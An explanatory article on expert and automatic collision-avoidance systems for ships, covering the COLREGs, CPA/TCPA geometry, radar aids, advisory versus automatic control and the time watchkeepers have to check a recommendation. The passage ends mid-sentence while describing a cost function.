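# Advice or Automatic Action: Expert Systems for Avoiding Collisions at Sea, and Why Watchkeepers and Machines Reason Differently

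## How a watchkeeper avoids a collision: the rules, the instruments and the geometry

Collision-avoidance systems for ships are programs that use the positions and movements of nearby vessels to work out how their own ship should keep clear. In the 1980s and 1990s engineers built many of them as expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. An advisory system proposes a manoeuvre to the officer on watch, while an automatic system carries it out. Both do part of the job of officers, who follow rules written for people and use instruments that leave the decision to them.

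### The officer and the task

At any moment of a voyage, one officer, the watchkeeper, is in charge of navigating the ship. AMSA's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's reprint of the international code, says that the watchkeeper represents the master (the captain) and has primary responsibility for safe navigation and for obeying the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). The watchkeeper keeps that responsibility even when the master is on the bridge, until the master specifically takes over and both understand this. A watchkeeper who is worried about the traffic, or in any doubt, must call the master at once, but must not delay urgent action until the master arrives. In daylight and easy conditions, the watchkeeper may also be the only lookout, provided that help can come to the bridge immediately.

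The watchkeeper first detects another ship, then judges whether the two risk colliding, decides which must give way, chooses a manoeuvre and checks that it is working. The time for this is limited. In *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules*, Salter considers two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each (a knot is one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, per hour). They close at 30 knots, so from six nautical miles apart they meet in 12 minutes. Two ferries at 22 knots each would meet in a little over eight minutes.

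Salter, a master mariner who explained the rules to engineers programming autonomous vessels, also calculated how much of that time the turn takes. If a ship needs five of its own lengths to turn through 90 degrees, a 35-metre ferry at 22 knots takes about 16 seconds and a 215-metre bulk carrier at 16 knots takes two minutes and ten seconds. The bulk carrier therefore has to start turning sooner, which leaves its watchkeeper less time to decide.

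### The rules

The COLREGs took effect in July 1977 and bind ships flying the flag of any state that has ratified them. The full text is in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration.

Rule 5 requires every ship to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight and hearing, and by whatever other means suit the conditions. Rule 7 requires the watchkeeper to use all appropriate means to find out whether a risk of collision exists, to treat any doubt as a risk, and not to make assumptions from scanty information, especially scanty radar information. It also gives a practical test, which is that a risk exists if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change. A risk can exist even when the bearing does change, particularly with a very large ship, a ship towing something, or any ship at close range.

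Which ship gives way depends on how the two are approaching each other.

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** A ship coming up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side) is overtaking, and must keep clear. At night an overtaking ship sees only the other's sternlight. It remains the overtaking ship until it is well past, even if its bearing later looks like that of a crossing ship.
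- **Head-on (Rule 14).** When two power-driven ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses, both turn to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side.
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** When two power-driven ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way. It must also avoid crossing ahead of the other ship "if the circumstances of the case admit".

The ship that must keep clear is the give-way vessel, and Rule 16 requires it to take early and substantial action. The other is the stand-on vessel, which under Rule 17 must at first hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. Once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking the action it should, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre. When the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone, the stand-on vessel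 must do whatever will best help. In a crossing, a power-driven stand-on vessel that uses its permission to manoeuvre should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a ship on its own port side. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, which presents a design for an autonomous surface vehicle, that the give-way vessel may at last be turning to starboard, and the two turns would bring the ships together. The give-way vessel must still keep clear, whatever the stand-on vessel does.

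Accidents can happen when two officers disagree about which of these encounters they are in. Salter describes two ships on slightly converging courses at nearly the same speed, one a little behind the other. The officer on the leading ship thinks the other ship is overtaking and must keep clear, while the officer on the following ship thinks the ships are crossing and the leading ship must keep clear. Both then stand on and wait. Salter compares this to the collision of the *Pacific Glory* and the *Allegro* in 1970, when both ships held on until about a minute before impact, turned away from each other too late, and struck stern to stern. Under Rule 13, a watchkeeper who doubts whether his ship is overtaking must assume that it is, but an officer who is sure he is crossing will not make that assumption.

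Under Rule 8, a manoeuvre should be positive, made in ample time, and large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar, which rules out a string of small alterations. With enough sea room, a change of course alone may be the best answer, as long as it does not create a new close encounter with another ship. The watchkeeper can also slow down or stop, which may be necessary just to gain time to think. The ships must pass at a safe distance, and the watchkeeper has to keep checking until the other ship is past and clear.

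Rule 2 qualifies all the others. Obeying the rules does not excuse a ship's owner, master or crew for neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamanship or the special circumstances called for. The watchkeeper may also have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

Rules 13 to 17 apply only when one ship can see the other by eye. In fog, when ships cannot see each other, Rule 19 applies instead and there is no stand-on vessel. A ship that detects another by radar alone must take avoiding action if a close encounter or a risk of collision is developing. Rule 18 sets an order of precedence among types of ship, under which a power-driven ship generally keeps clear of sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing and vessels that cannot manoeuvre freely.

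Of all the rules that decide an ordinary encounter in clear weather between two power-driven ships, only the overtaking rule contains a figure, the 22.5 degrees. The rest depend on phrases like these:

| Words in the rules | Rule | What the watchkeeper has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "in ample time" | 8 | How many minutes or miles ahead to act |
| "readily apparent to another vessel" | 8 | How many degrees to turn, or how much to slow |
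| "safe distance" | 8 | How close a pass is acceptable |
| "good seamanship" | 8 | What a competent officer would do here |
| "nearly reciprocal courses" | 14 | Where head-on ends and crossing begins |
| "early and substantial action" | 16 | When to start and how far to go |
| "as soon as it becomes apparent" | 17 | When the stand-on vessel may stop waiting |

Courts have supplied some of the numbers missing from the rules. Eriksen and colleagues report that court decisions indicate a situation is head-on when the courses are within about six degrees of exactly opposite. Officers still choose most of the numbers on the spot, but a programmer has to set them in advance.

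### The geometry

Watchkeepers measure collision risk with two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two ships will reach if both hold their course and speed, and the time to CPA (TCPA) is the time until then. Salter notes that seafarers use the CPA to rank several ships by risk, and that masters write a CPA into their standing orders. Those orders define "safe distance" as a number for the master's own ship.

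Both come from the position and velocity of the other ship relative to one's own. Call the relative position **r** and the relative velocity **v** (the other ship's velocity minus one's own). After a time t the other ship is at **r** + **v**t. The square of its distance is |**r**|² + 2t(**r**·**v**) + t²|**v**|², and this is smallest when

TCPA = −(**r**·**v**) / |**v**|²

Putting that time back in gives the distance:

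CPA = |**r** + **v**·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If **v** is zero, the ships are on the same course at the same speed, so the distance between them never changes and there is no TCPA to calculate.

For example, one ship is heading north at 15 knots, and another, four miles north and four miles east of it, is heading west at 12 knots. In east and north components, **r** is (4, 4) and **v** is (−12, −15). Then **r**·**v** is −108 and |**v**|² is 369, so TCPA is 0.293 hours, or 17.6 minutes, and CPA is 0.62 miles. The northbound ship has the other on its starboard side, so it must give way under Rule 15. If it keeps its course and speed, it will cross 0.8 miles ahead of the other's bow, which it should avoid under the same rule.

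The same geometry explains the compass test in Rule 7. The bearing changes at a rate of CPA × |**v**| / |**r**|² (in radians per unit of time), so a constant bearing with a falling range means a CPA of zero. Because the range is squared, the formula also explains the rule's warning about close range. Suppose two ships with a relative speed of 20 knots will pass a tenth of a mile apart, which is under 200 metres and a near miss for large ships. At six miles the bearing changes by about a twentieth of a degree per minute, which no one would notice. At one mile it changes by nearly two degrees per minute. An officer who first looks at that stage sees the bearing clearly changing and may wrongly conclude that there is no risk of collision.

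### The instruments

Officers used to get these numbers by marking another ship's successive radar positions by hand and drawing a line through them. An automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) now does this for them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wrote in its *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995) that the device should let observers handle several ships as well as they could handle one by hand. An ARPA repeatedly measures each target's range and bearing, works out its relative motion, adds its own ship's motion to get the target's true course and speed, and extends the result in a straight line.

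IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment* sets the standard for radars installed since July 2008. The watchkeeper can select any tracked target and read its range, bearing, CPA, TCPA, course and speed. An alarm goes off when a target's CPA and TCPA both fall below limits that the user sets. In *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, a simulator study, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) chose a CPA of 0.5 miles and a TCPA of 20 to 24 minutes as realistic limits for that system. With a half-mile CPA limit on its radar, the northbound ship above would get no alarm.

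A reading of 0.62 miles should probably still cause concern, because the CPA on the screen is an estimate. The 1995 standard allowed an error in CPA (at 95% probability) of 1.6 to 2.0 miles after one minute of steady tracking, and of 0.5 to 0.7 miles after three minutes, depending on the test encounter. On a set that only just met that standard, a watchkeeper could not safely distinguish a reading of 0.62 miles from a collision course. When either ship turns, the device may again need up to three minutes to show the new predicted motion, and two ships closing at 30 knots cover a mile and a half in that time. A watchkeeper who has just altered course therefore can't immediately confirm from the plot that the turn worked. Trackers can also make cruder mistakes, such as attaching one ship's echoes to another ship's track.

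The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a second source of information about other ships. Ships broadcast their name, position, size, course and speed, and other ships' radars and charts display them. AIS identifies the other ship, which radar can't do, but it depends on the data that ship sends. The trade body British Marine, reporting on an IMO sub-committee meeting, calls AIS inherently open and long known to be susceptible to manipulation. When radar and AIS data for a ship agree, the radar standard requires the display to merge them and show the AIS version by default. When they differ by enough, the display shows two targets, and the standard specifies that no alarm should sound, so the watchkeeper has to notice the discrepancy.

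Neither source shows whether the water is deep enough for the ship to turn into. The watchkeeper checks this on the electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which shows the ship on a digital chart. Aylward and colleagues explain that its look-ahead function compares the charted depths with safety settings the officer has entered and warns of a possible grounding. There may not be enough sea room for a turn that would clear another ship, which is one reason the usual manoeuvre may not be possible.

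Of these tools, ARPA's trial manoeuvre comes closest to a collision-avoidance system. The watchkeeper enters a course or speed and, optionally, a delay before the change. The radar simulates the effect on every tracked target while real tracking continues in the background. Under the current standard, the simulation must account for how the ship handles, and the display must include a countdown to the manoeuvre. IMO requires the function only on ships of 10,000 gross tonnage and above.

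Suppose the northbound ship's watchkeeper uses the trial manoeuvre to test a turn of 30 degrees to starboard. If the turn is treated as instantaneous, the CPA rises from 0.62 to 1.1 miles, and the ship passes behind the other. A turn of 30 degrees to port gives a CPA of 2.5 miles, but it takes the ship across the other's bow, which Rule 15 requires it to avoid where it can. Someone choosing by the largest CPA would therefore pick the wrong turn. The trial manoeuvre correctly predicts the result of either turn, but the watchkeeper has to know which one to make.

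It also assumes that the other ship will keep its course and speed. This is reasonable when the other ship is the stand-on vessel in a crossing, because Rule 17 at first requires it to do so. In a head-on meeting, both ships should turn to starboard, so the simulated pass will differ from the real one if the other watchkeeper obeys the rules.

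## Recommending a manoeuvre and carrying one out

The trial manoeuvre tests a turn that the watchkeeper has already thought of, whereas a collision-avoidance system finds the turn itself and either shows it to the watchkeeper or carries it out. Showing the turn and carrying it out can use the same calculation, but they differ in how the answer gets from the program to the rudder and in who can catch a mistake on the way.

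### Two control loops

With an advisory system, the watchkeeper is part of the control loop, the cycle of measuring, deciding, acting and measuring again. The program takes in data from the radar, AIS and chart, along with the ship's own course and speed. The watchkeeper reads the same instruments and also looks out of the window. The program displays a manoeuvre, which the watchkeeper compares with their own view of the encounter and then accepts, changes or ignores. When the watchkeeper orders a new course, the ship turns and the instruments measure its new motion. The ship does not carry out a wrong recommendation unless the watchkeeper agrees to it.

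An automatic system takes in similar data, but a guidance program chooses the manoeuvre and a control program converts it into rudder and engine commands, without anyone having to agree. A person may be supervising from the bridge or from shore, but an error can reach the rudder before that person notices it. The program catches only the errors that its designers gave it a way to detect.

*A ship collision avoidance system for human-machine cooperation during collision avoidance* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a ship with a manual loop, an automatic loop and a switch between them. Very little information passes between the two loops. The automatic loop might produce a set of forces to apply in each direction, which an officer can't readily turn into helm orders. A planned path is easier to read, but it is hard to follow by hand while reaching each waypoint on schedule. If an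 operator sees that the automatic system is about to break a rule and switches to manual, they have to analyse the encounter again, find a safe manoeuvre and carry it out, with less time than they would have had at the start. An automatic system therefore doesn't become an advisory system just because its output is shown on a screen.

The simulator study by Aylward and colleagues used Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), an advisory system from the marine equipment company Wärtsilä. AIM suggests changes of course or speed and shows how the traffic would develop after each one. In the simulator it received AIS data but no radar data, so an officer who compared a suggestion with the radar was using measurements that AIM lacked, which can catch bad input. If the officer and AIM both rely on the same faulty AIS report, their agreement is little evidence that the suggestion is right.

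### Four functions

"Automatic" is an imprecise word for a ship, because its bridge already has a good deal of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is more exact, dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent.

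An ARPA automates much of the first two stages by tracking ships and calculating their CPAs. An autopilot automates part of the fourth by holding a course that an officer has chosen. Aylward and colleagues place AIM in the first three stages. They count decision selection as only partly automated, because the officer still chooses whether to follow AIM's suggestion and carries out any manoeuvre.

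Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues apply the same four stages to a supervised automatic system in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. They note that the last stage involves only execution, not information processing. So an advisory system and an automatic one could run identical software up to that stage. Automating the last stage still changes the person's job from navigating the ship to supervising a system that navigates it.

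The stages also help to locate errors, since each one needs a different check:

- **Acquiring:** the program may have missed a small boat, which the watchkeeper might see from the window or on radar.
- **Analysing:** it may have predicted a straight track for a ship that is turning. The watchkeeper can look for a change in the other ship's heading.
- **Selecting:** it may have chosen a turn to port where the rules call for starboard, which takes knowledge of the COLREGs to spot.
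- **Acting:** the rudder may not have moved as commanded, and the rudder indicator would show this.

A watchkeeper who looks only at the proposed turn will probably notice if it is wrongly to port. A boat missing from the display is harder to notice, because the turn can look sensible when the boat isn't shown.

### Options, consent and veto

Several arrangements lie between a program that only advises and one that acts unsupervised. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-step scale of them in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. Four arrangements matter most for a ship avoiding a collision.

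| Arrangement | The watchkeeper's part | If the watchkeeper does nothing | What the machine has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several options | Picks one and carries it out | The ship holds its course | Safe options, with enough detail to compare them |
| One proposal needing consent | Approves or refuses | The ship holds its course | A sound proposal, early enough to check |
| Action unless vetoed | Can stop the manoeuvre within a set time | The ship manoeuvres | A decision fit to go ahead unchecked, and adequate warning |
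| Action reported afterwards | Learns of the manoeuvre and can only correct it | The ship has already manoeuvred | A correct decision, and detection of cases it cannot handle |

Huang and colleagues classify a program's output by what the operator can do with it. Given a single safe manoeuvre, the operator can accept it or take over. If the program has picked the best manoeuvre using a scoring formula, the operator can also change the formula and ask again. A display of a range of safe courses and speeds lets the operator choose freely within it. The most flexible display shows every course and speed that would lead to a collision, so watchkeepers can test a manoeuvre of their own. The program is then checking the watchkeeper's choice, and the watchkeeper may not need to follow its reasoning at all. They still have to check the data behind the display and whether the manoeuvre obeys the rules.

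Requiring consent protects the ship only if the person checks the recommendation before agreeing. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three aids in a laboratory simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. One diagnosed faults, another also listed the repairs for the participant to make, and a third carried out the repairs once the participant confirmed them. Automation generally improved performance and reduced workload. But participants who had only had to confirm repairs had trouble when they went back to working by hand, and insufficient checking appeared with all three aids, including the one that required consent. The participants were engineering students doing an unfamiliar task indoors, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a ship's bridge.

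Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Lorenz and others, in which people whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent longer cross-checking its diagnoses than people whose aid only recommended actions. The veto group also coped better when the automation failed completely. Manzey and colleagues are cautious about this result because the veto came with a fixed time limit that the other condition lacked, and because practice strongly affected performance. The result still counts against assuming that people always check less when automation does more of the work.

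If the watchkeeper is busy, asleep or undecided, a ship whose system requires consent carries on towards the danger, while one whose system only allows a veto turns. Huang and colleagues cite accident research in which officers often acted too late, or not at all, which favours the veto. But a turn that nobody checked, such as a stand-on vessel's turn to port, can also create a collision risk. Reporting the action only afterwards increases this danger, because the other ship may have responded to the turn by the time the watchkeeper objects. Turning back would then produce the kind of confusing sequence that Rule 8 is meant to prevent.

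### What the IMO's degrees classify

The IMO's own scale has four degrees of autonomy. In degree 1, according to the definition Aylward and colleagues quote, seafarers are on board to operate and control the ship. Some operations may be automated, and at times unsupervised, as long as the seafarers are ready to take control. Ships in degrees 2 and 3 are controlled remotely, but only those in degree 2 have seafarers on board. In degree 4, the ship's system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

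These degrees mostly describe where the people are. A ship with AIM is degree 1. A ship that alters course by itself unless an officer vetoes the turn could also be degree 1, if the officer is on board and ready to take over. An operator ashore might steer a degree 3 ship by hand, with no more help than a radar gives. That ship has a higher degree of autonomy than the one that alters course by itself, even though a person makes every decision about avoiding collisions.

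The IMO used its degrees in a review of how its existing treaties would apply to autonomous ships, and for that purpose it makes sense to ask whether a ship has a crew. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their kind of description is needed to distinguish who chooses a turn from who makes it.

The IMO's non-mandatory MASS Code, in force since July 2026, goes some way towards focusing on functions. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it addresses autonomous or remote operation of a ship's "key functions and systems". In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore sees an apparent contradiction in the code, because an autonomous ship performs at least some functions without human intervention, but the code also requires human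 oversight and control.

### Being right and being believed

An automatic system has to be right without a watchkeeper checking its decisions. A program that ignores the depth of the water may still be useful as an adviser, because the watchkeeper can look at the chart before turning, but it can run the ship aground if it controls the rudder. AIM's calculations also assume that other ships hold their course and speed. An officer who sees one start to turn can allow for this, whereas an automatic system would have to detect the turn and plan again. It also has to detect when it cannot handle an encounter, such as when its sensors disagree or no manoeuvre satisfies all the rules, early enough to slow down safely or hand over to a person.

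An advisory system can rely on the watchkeeper for some of this, but unlike with an automatic system, even correct advice helps only if the watchkeeper understands it and believes it in time. Officers in the AIM study called the system a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it made its suggestions. They also recognised that more information could overload them. Explanations take time to read, during which the ships keep getting closer.

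An advisory system must rarely be wrong, even when a person decides whether to act on its advice. In two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other followed an aid's wrong diagnosis.

### The time budget

Suppose the northbound ship from the earlier example, still making 15 knots, is on a collision course with a ship heading west at 8 knots. The two speeds are at right angles, so the ships close at √(15² + 8²) = 17 knots. Every minute therefore uses up 17/60, or about 0.28, nautical miles. The northbound ship must again give way. Its advisory system suggests a turn to starboard, and the watchkeeper now has to:

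1. notice the suggestion and find the ship it refers to;
2. compare that ship's position, course and speed with the radar, the AIS data and the view from the window;
3. decide which rule applies and whether the suggested turn obeys it;
4. look for shallow water or a third ship in the way;
5. run a trial manoeuvre, perhaps for an alternative turn as well;
6. decide, and call the master if in doubt;
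7. order the turn and wait for the ship to respond;
8. watch the radar until it shows that the turn has worked.

An automatic system doesn't need to perform the first six steps the way a person does, though it must make equivalent checks in software. It can't avoid the last two steps, which may take a large ship about five minutes.

The cost of a delay is easy to calculate. On a collision course, the CPA that a given turn produces is proportional to the distance between the ships when the turn takes effect. For these two ships, a 30-degree turn to starboard gives a CPA of 0.37 times that distance, and a 60-degree turn gives 0.67 times. If the advice appears at six miles, and one treats the turn as instantaneous, the results are:

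| Minutes from advice to turn | Distance left (miles) | CPA after 30° turn (miles) | CPA after 60° turn (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

With the smaller turn, each minute spent checking reduces the passing distance by about a tenth of a mile. A larger turn recovers some of that distance, if there is enough sea room.

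Now suppose the master wants to pass at least a mile off. The 30-degree turn has to take effect 9.4 minutes before the collision would happen. If the advice appears 20 minutes before the closest approach, the low end of the range in the AIM study, the watchkeeper has 10.6 minutes before that point. Allowing two minutes for the turn and three for the radar to confirm it, so that a second manoeuvre is still possible if the first fails, leaves a little under six minutes to check the advice. That seems enough for one ship in open water, but it may not be enough in heavy traffic, where the suggestion can also change during the check because AIM updates continuously.

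A consent step leaves too little room to manoeuvre when the check takes longer than the time available, which can happen if the danger appears late. If the westbound ship turns onto its collision course only three miles away, and the radar takes three minutes to show this, the ships are 2.15 miles apart by the time a system that relies on the radar can give sound advice. An immediate 30-degree turn would give a CPA of 0.8 miles. After a three-minute check, the same turn would give 0.5 miles, and even a 60-degree turn would give less than 0.9. High speed has a similar effect, since two ferries meeting head-on at 22 knots each close nearly three-quarters of a mile per minute.

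A designer can set the system to advise earlier, but the traffic then has more time to change before anyone acts. An automatic system can also give its supervisor some notice. The display that van de Merwe and colleagues propose draws the ship's planned track in three six-minute steps, which cover about five miles of approach at a closing speed of 17 knots. If the supervisor checks the plan before the system acts on it, a veto need not be a last-second decision.

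Earlier advice is least useful to the stand-on vessel, because under Rule 17 its system can't properly recommend a turn until the other ship is clearly failing to give way. If that becomes apparent at two miles, with the ships closing at 17 knots, seven minutes remain to check the recommendation, make the turn and, if necessary, try again.

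## How the machine arrives at a manoeuvre: rules, cost functions and learned policies

How long a watchkeeper needs to check a recommendation depends partly on how the program arrived at it. Roughly speaking, a rule-based expert system classifies the encounter, works out which ship must give way and then chooses a turn, so the watchkeeper can go through the same steps and look for a mistake. Optimisers instead predict the results of many manoeuvres and pick the one with the lowest cost-function value. Learned policies use a neural network, in effect a very large adjustable formula, to turn measurements into commands.

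The northbound ship's first encounter, with the ship heading west at 12 knots, is a useful test for rules, cost functions and learned policies. If neither ship manoeuvres, the northbound ship will cross ahead of the other, with a CPA of 0.62 miles and a TCPA of 17.6 minutes.

### Rule-based expert systems

Besides its if-then rules, an expert system has a set of facts about the current situation and an inference engine, which is the program that applies the rules to the facts. A much simplified set of rules for this encounter might be:

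1. If the CPA is under one mile and the TCPA is under 20 minutes, there is a risk of collision.
2. If there is a risk of collision, the other ship is on the starboard side, and the ships are neither head-on nor overtaking, then this is a crossing and own ship must give way.
3. If own ship must give way in a crossing, propose the smallest turn to starboard that gives a CPA of at least one mile.
4. If the new course leads into shallow water or close to a third ship, reject the turn and try slowing down.

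The CPA and TCPA satisfy rule 1, so the engine adds "risk of collision" to its facts. This new fact and the other ship's bearing, 45 degrees to starboard, satisfy rule 2, whose conclusion triggers rule 3. If the program tries turns in steps of 15 degrees, the CPA would fall to 0.3 miles with the first turn, because the northbound ship would no longer get clear across the other's bow but would not pass well behind it either. A turn of 30 degrees gives a CPA of 1.1 miles, so the program recommends that turn unless rule 4 rejects it.

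This way of working from facts to a conclusion is called forward chaining. Prolog, a programming language built around logical rules, normally starts instead from a question, such as which manoeuvre is acceptable, and searches for rules and facts that would answer it.

A watchkeeper would recognise all these steps. They might think one mile is too close, or see that no rule mentions the fishing boat ahead, but a list of the rules that fired would show them where they disagree with the program. The program is weak in situations the programmer didn't provide for. If own ship must turn for one ship and hold its course for another, the program needs a further rule to settle the conflict, and the COLREGs don't supply one for every combination.

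One of the early systems came from Liverpool Polytechnic. *Knowledge-based collision avoidance* (Coenen, Smeaton and Bole, 1989) reported preliminary studies, and *Information processing in navigation* (Smeaton and Coenen, 1989) outlined the system's main stages: analysing the encounter, generating a manoeuvre and checking it against geographic constraints, with a link to an electronic chart. *Developing an intelligent marine navigation system* (Smeaton and Coenen, 1990) described how the program applied rules from the international regulations and from experienced mariners to radar data.

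The Liverpool system only gave advice. A later prototype took all its data from sensors and a chart database, so the officer didn't have to type anything in. Experienced master mariners tried it in a simulator, and its developers found the results encouraging, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often the mariners agreed with it. Coenen's *KBS in Marine Navigation* (1999; KBS stands for knowledge-based systems) reports that the program began in Prolog and later moved to the language C, and that the latest version was in commercial evaluation trials. Another page with the same update date, Coenen's *Information Technology in Marine Navigation* (1999), describes the wider line of work as largely "dormant" after a 1998 effort to combine such advisers with electronic charts.

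### A piloting adviser on an oil tanker

A more thoroughly observed system, the Shipboard Piloting Expert System (SPES), went to sea on a tanker. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State began building it after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. *Smart Charts, Smart Bridge* (Grabowski and Sanborn, 1995) describes how SPES worked as part of an integrated bridge, which brings a ship's navigation and control equipment together at one workstation. SPES displayed its advice on the electronic chart the crew already used, so it didn't need its own screen.

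The program started from the voyage plan and checked for anything that put the plan at risk. It raised an alert for a possible concern, such as a ship eight miles away with a predicted CPA under two miles, and an alarm for a more serious one, such as a CPA under one mile in fog. The westbound ship in the example, 5.7 miles away with a CPA of 0.62 miles, would presumably have set off at least an alert. The program updated its reasoning every 15 to 24 seconds, during which the distance between two ships closing at 30 knots shrinks by at most 0.2 miles.

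Grabowski and Sanborn illustrate SPES with the tanker *Exxon Benicia* heading into Prince William Sound. SPES tracks a loaded tanker coming the other way but raises no alarm, because it compares that tanker's course with the traffic separation scheme (a set of one-way lanes for ships) and finds it in the correct lane. An officer with local knowledge would reason the same way. A cruise ship then approaches, and when it is less than eight miles away SPES identifies a crossing with a risk of collision, sounds the alarm and recommends a turn to starboard. The captain and the pilot (a local expert who guides ships through the area) had already planned to go round the cruise ship's stern, so they accept the recommendation on the touchscreen. They could also have changed or rejected it. Once they accept, SPES raises no new alarm about the cruise ship unless the *Exxon Benicia* leaves the agreed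 course.

The cruise ship's position in the example is puzzling. Grabowski and Sanborn place it on the tanker's starboard quarter, between the beam and the stern, but do not give its bearing. If it was far enough behind the beam to count as overtaking, the tanker was the stand-on vessel. Because SPES works with named types of encounter, an officer could tell whether the cruise ship was overtaking by checking one bearing.

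Grabowski and Sanborn report observations, made from August 1992 to January 1995, of crews using SPES aboard the *Benicia*, a 970-foot tanker running between Alaska and the US West Coast. Some crews used it constantly and others less, and they used it more when the captain was openly enthusiastic. Masters and pilots tended to discuss its reasoning and recommendations, whereas junior officers, who knew the route less well, more often looked up the current track, the next track and the weather. Nobody found it very useful for docking, because it contained little knowledge about that task and people preferred to look outside.

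Grabowski and Sanborn call this "anecdotal validation". They helped build the system, did not compare the *Benicia* with a ship that lacked it, and did not report an acceptance rate. Their account shows that crews will consult an expert system on a working ship over many months, and that experienced people will discuss its reasoning. It gives little evidence about whether the advice made anyone safer.

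### The Japanese systems and the case for changing the rules

Researchers at Hiroshima University also designed their system to support an officer. In Kose, Misiag and colleagues (1994), *Research on the Advanced Ship Navigation System*, the team studied how veteran navigators made decisions in heavy traffic on a real-time simulator. The resulting expert system proposed a new course based on the type of encounter, the traffic rules, navigators' usual practice, and the degree of risk and loss. Considering risk and loss brings it close to an optimiser, since this involves weighing outcomes as well as applying rules.

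The system also predicted what the other ship would do, which a trial manoeuvre does not. Kose, Ishioka and colleagues (1995), in *A Study on a Collision Avoidance Expert System for Decision-Making Support*, tested this in a ship-handling simulator and concluded that navigators analysed the situation better when they had the prediction. It helped most when they met several ships in congested water or another ship in a curved channel. In a bend, a straight-line prediction can wrongly indicate a collision, because both ships are about to turn with the channel. The officer can also check the prediction before any recommendation appears, by watching whether the other ship moves as predicted.

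Other Japanese researchers wanted the machine to act automatically. Grabowski and Sanborn cite a 1991 paper by Kasai and colleagues on a knowledge-based approach to the autonomous piloting and control of ships.

Perkins (1996), in *International Collision Regulations for Automatic Collision Avoidance*, argued that fully automatic collision avoidance would first require a change in the law. Two ships can coordinate only if they agree on whether there is a risk, what each should do and when, and he concluded that the COLREGs do not ensure this. He wrote a short set of numerical rules that did not depend on what anyone could see, and had mariners apply them to two-ship encounters on a simulator. He then asked them what action they would find agreeable and compared it with what they usually did. He ran only a few experiments, so they mainly show which questions a larger study should ask. Perkins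 considered having people follow rules that a program could apply exactly, whereas most engineers were trying to make a program reason from rules written for people. Under his approach, an officer could check a recommendation with arithmetic.

### Optimisers: scoring every candidate

When rules conflict, adding more of them does not remove the need for judgement. Newman and co-authors (2006), working on unmanned craft, noted that the COLREGs rely heavily on human common sense, especially when several rules apply at once. They therefore treated the rules as objectives and looked for the action that best satisfies them together.

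Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro (2016), in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, proposed a simple and influential way to do this. It is a form of model predictive control, which uses a model to predict the results of possible actions, starts carrying out the best one, and then recalculates from new measurements. The program works in a cycle:

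1. It extends every other ship's track in a straight line from its latest position and velocity.
2. It takes 13 changes of course, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, and combines each with four engine commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. This gives 52 candidates, one of which is to carry on as planned.
3. It simulates own ship carrying out each candidate, including how the ship turns and how wind and current push it.
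4. It gives each candidate a total cost.
5. It sends the cheapest one to the autopilot and starts again, typically every five seconds.

In effect, the program runs 52 trial manoeuvres and chooses one, a choice that a radar leaves to the watchkeeper. Because it tries them all, it always finds the one with the lowest value of the cost function, but a better manoeuvre may exist outside the list. Allowing one planned change of course or speed along the way would raise the number of combinations to 52 × 52, or 2,704.

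The method is still in use. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to study explanations, partly because its total cost is the sum of seven terms. Each term corresponds fairly closely to a question an officer might ask.

| Cost term | What raises the cost | The officer's nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | Passing too close to another moving ship | Is the CPA large enough? |
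| COLREGs | Breaking one of the encoded rules | Does the turn obey the rules? |
| COLREGs transition | Switching behaviour during an encounter | Will this confuse the other ship? |
| Speed deviation | Departing from the planned speed | Do we need to slow down? |
| Course deviation | Departing from the planned course | How far off our route will this take us? |
| Speed variation | Changing the previous speed command | Can we leave the engines alone? |
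| Course variation | Changing the previous course command | Can we stay with the turn we've begun? |

The original version by Johansen and colleagues had a term for running aground but none for transitions. Jose and colleagues did not need the grounding term because they tested encounters without grounding hazards, but a ship near the coast would need it.

The collision term shows how a formula can stand in for judgement. In the version by Johansen and colleagues, it is zero as long as the ships stay farther apart than a chosen safe distance. Inside that distance it equals

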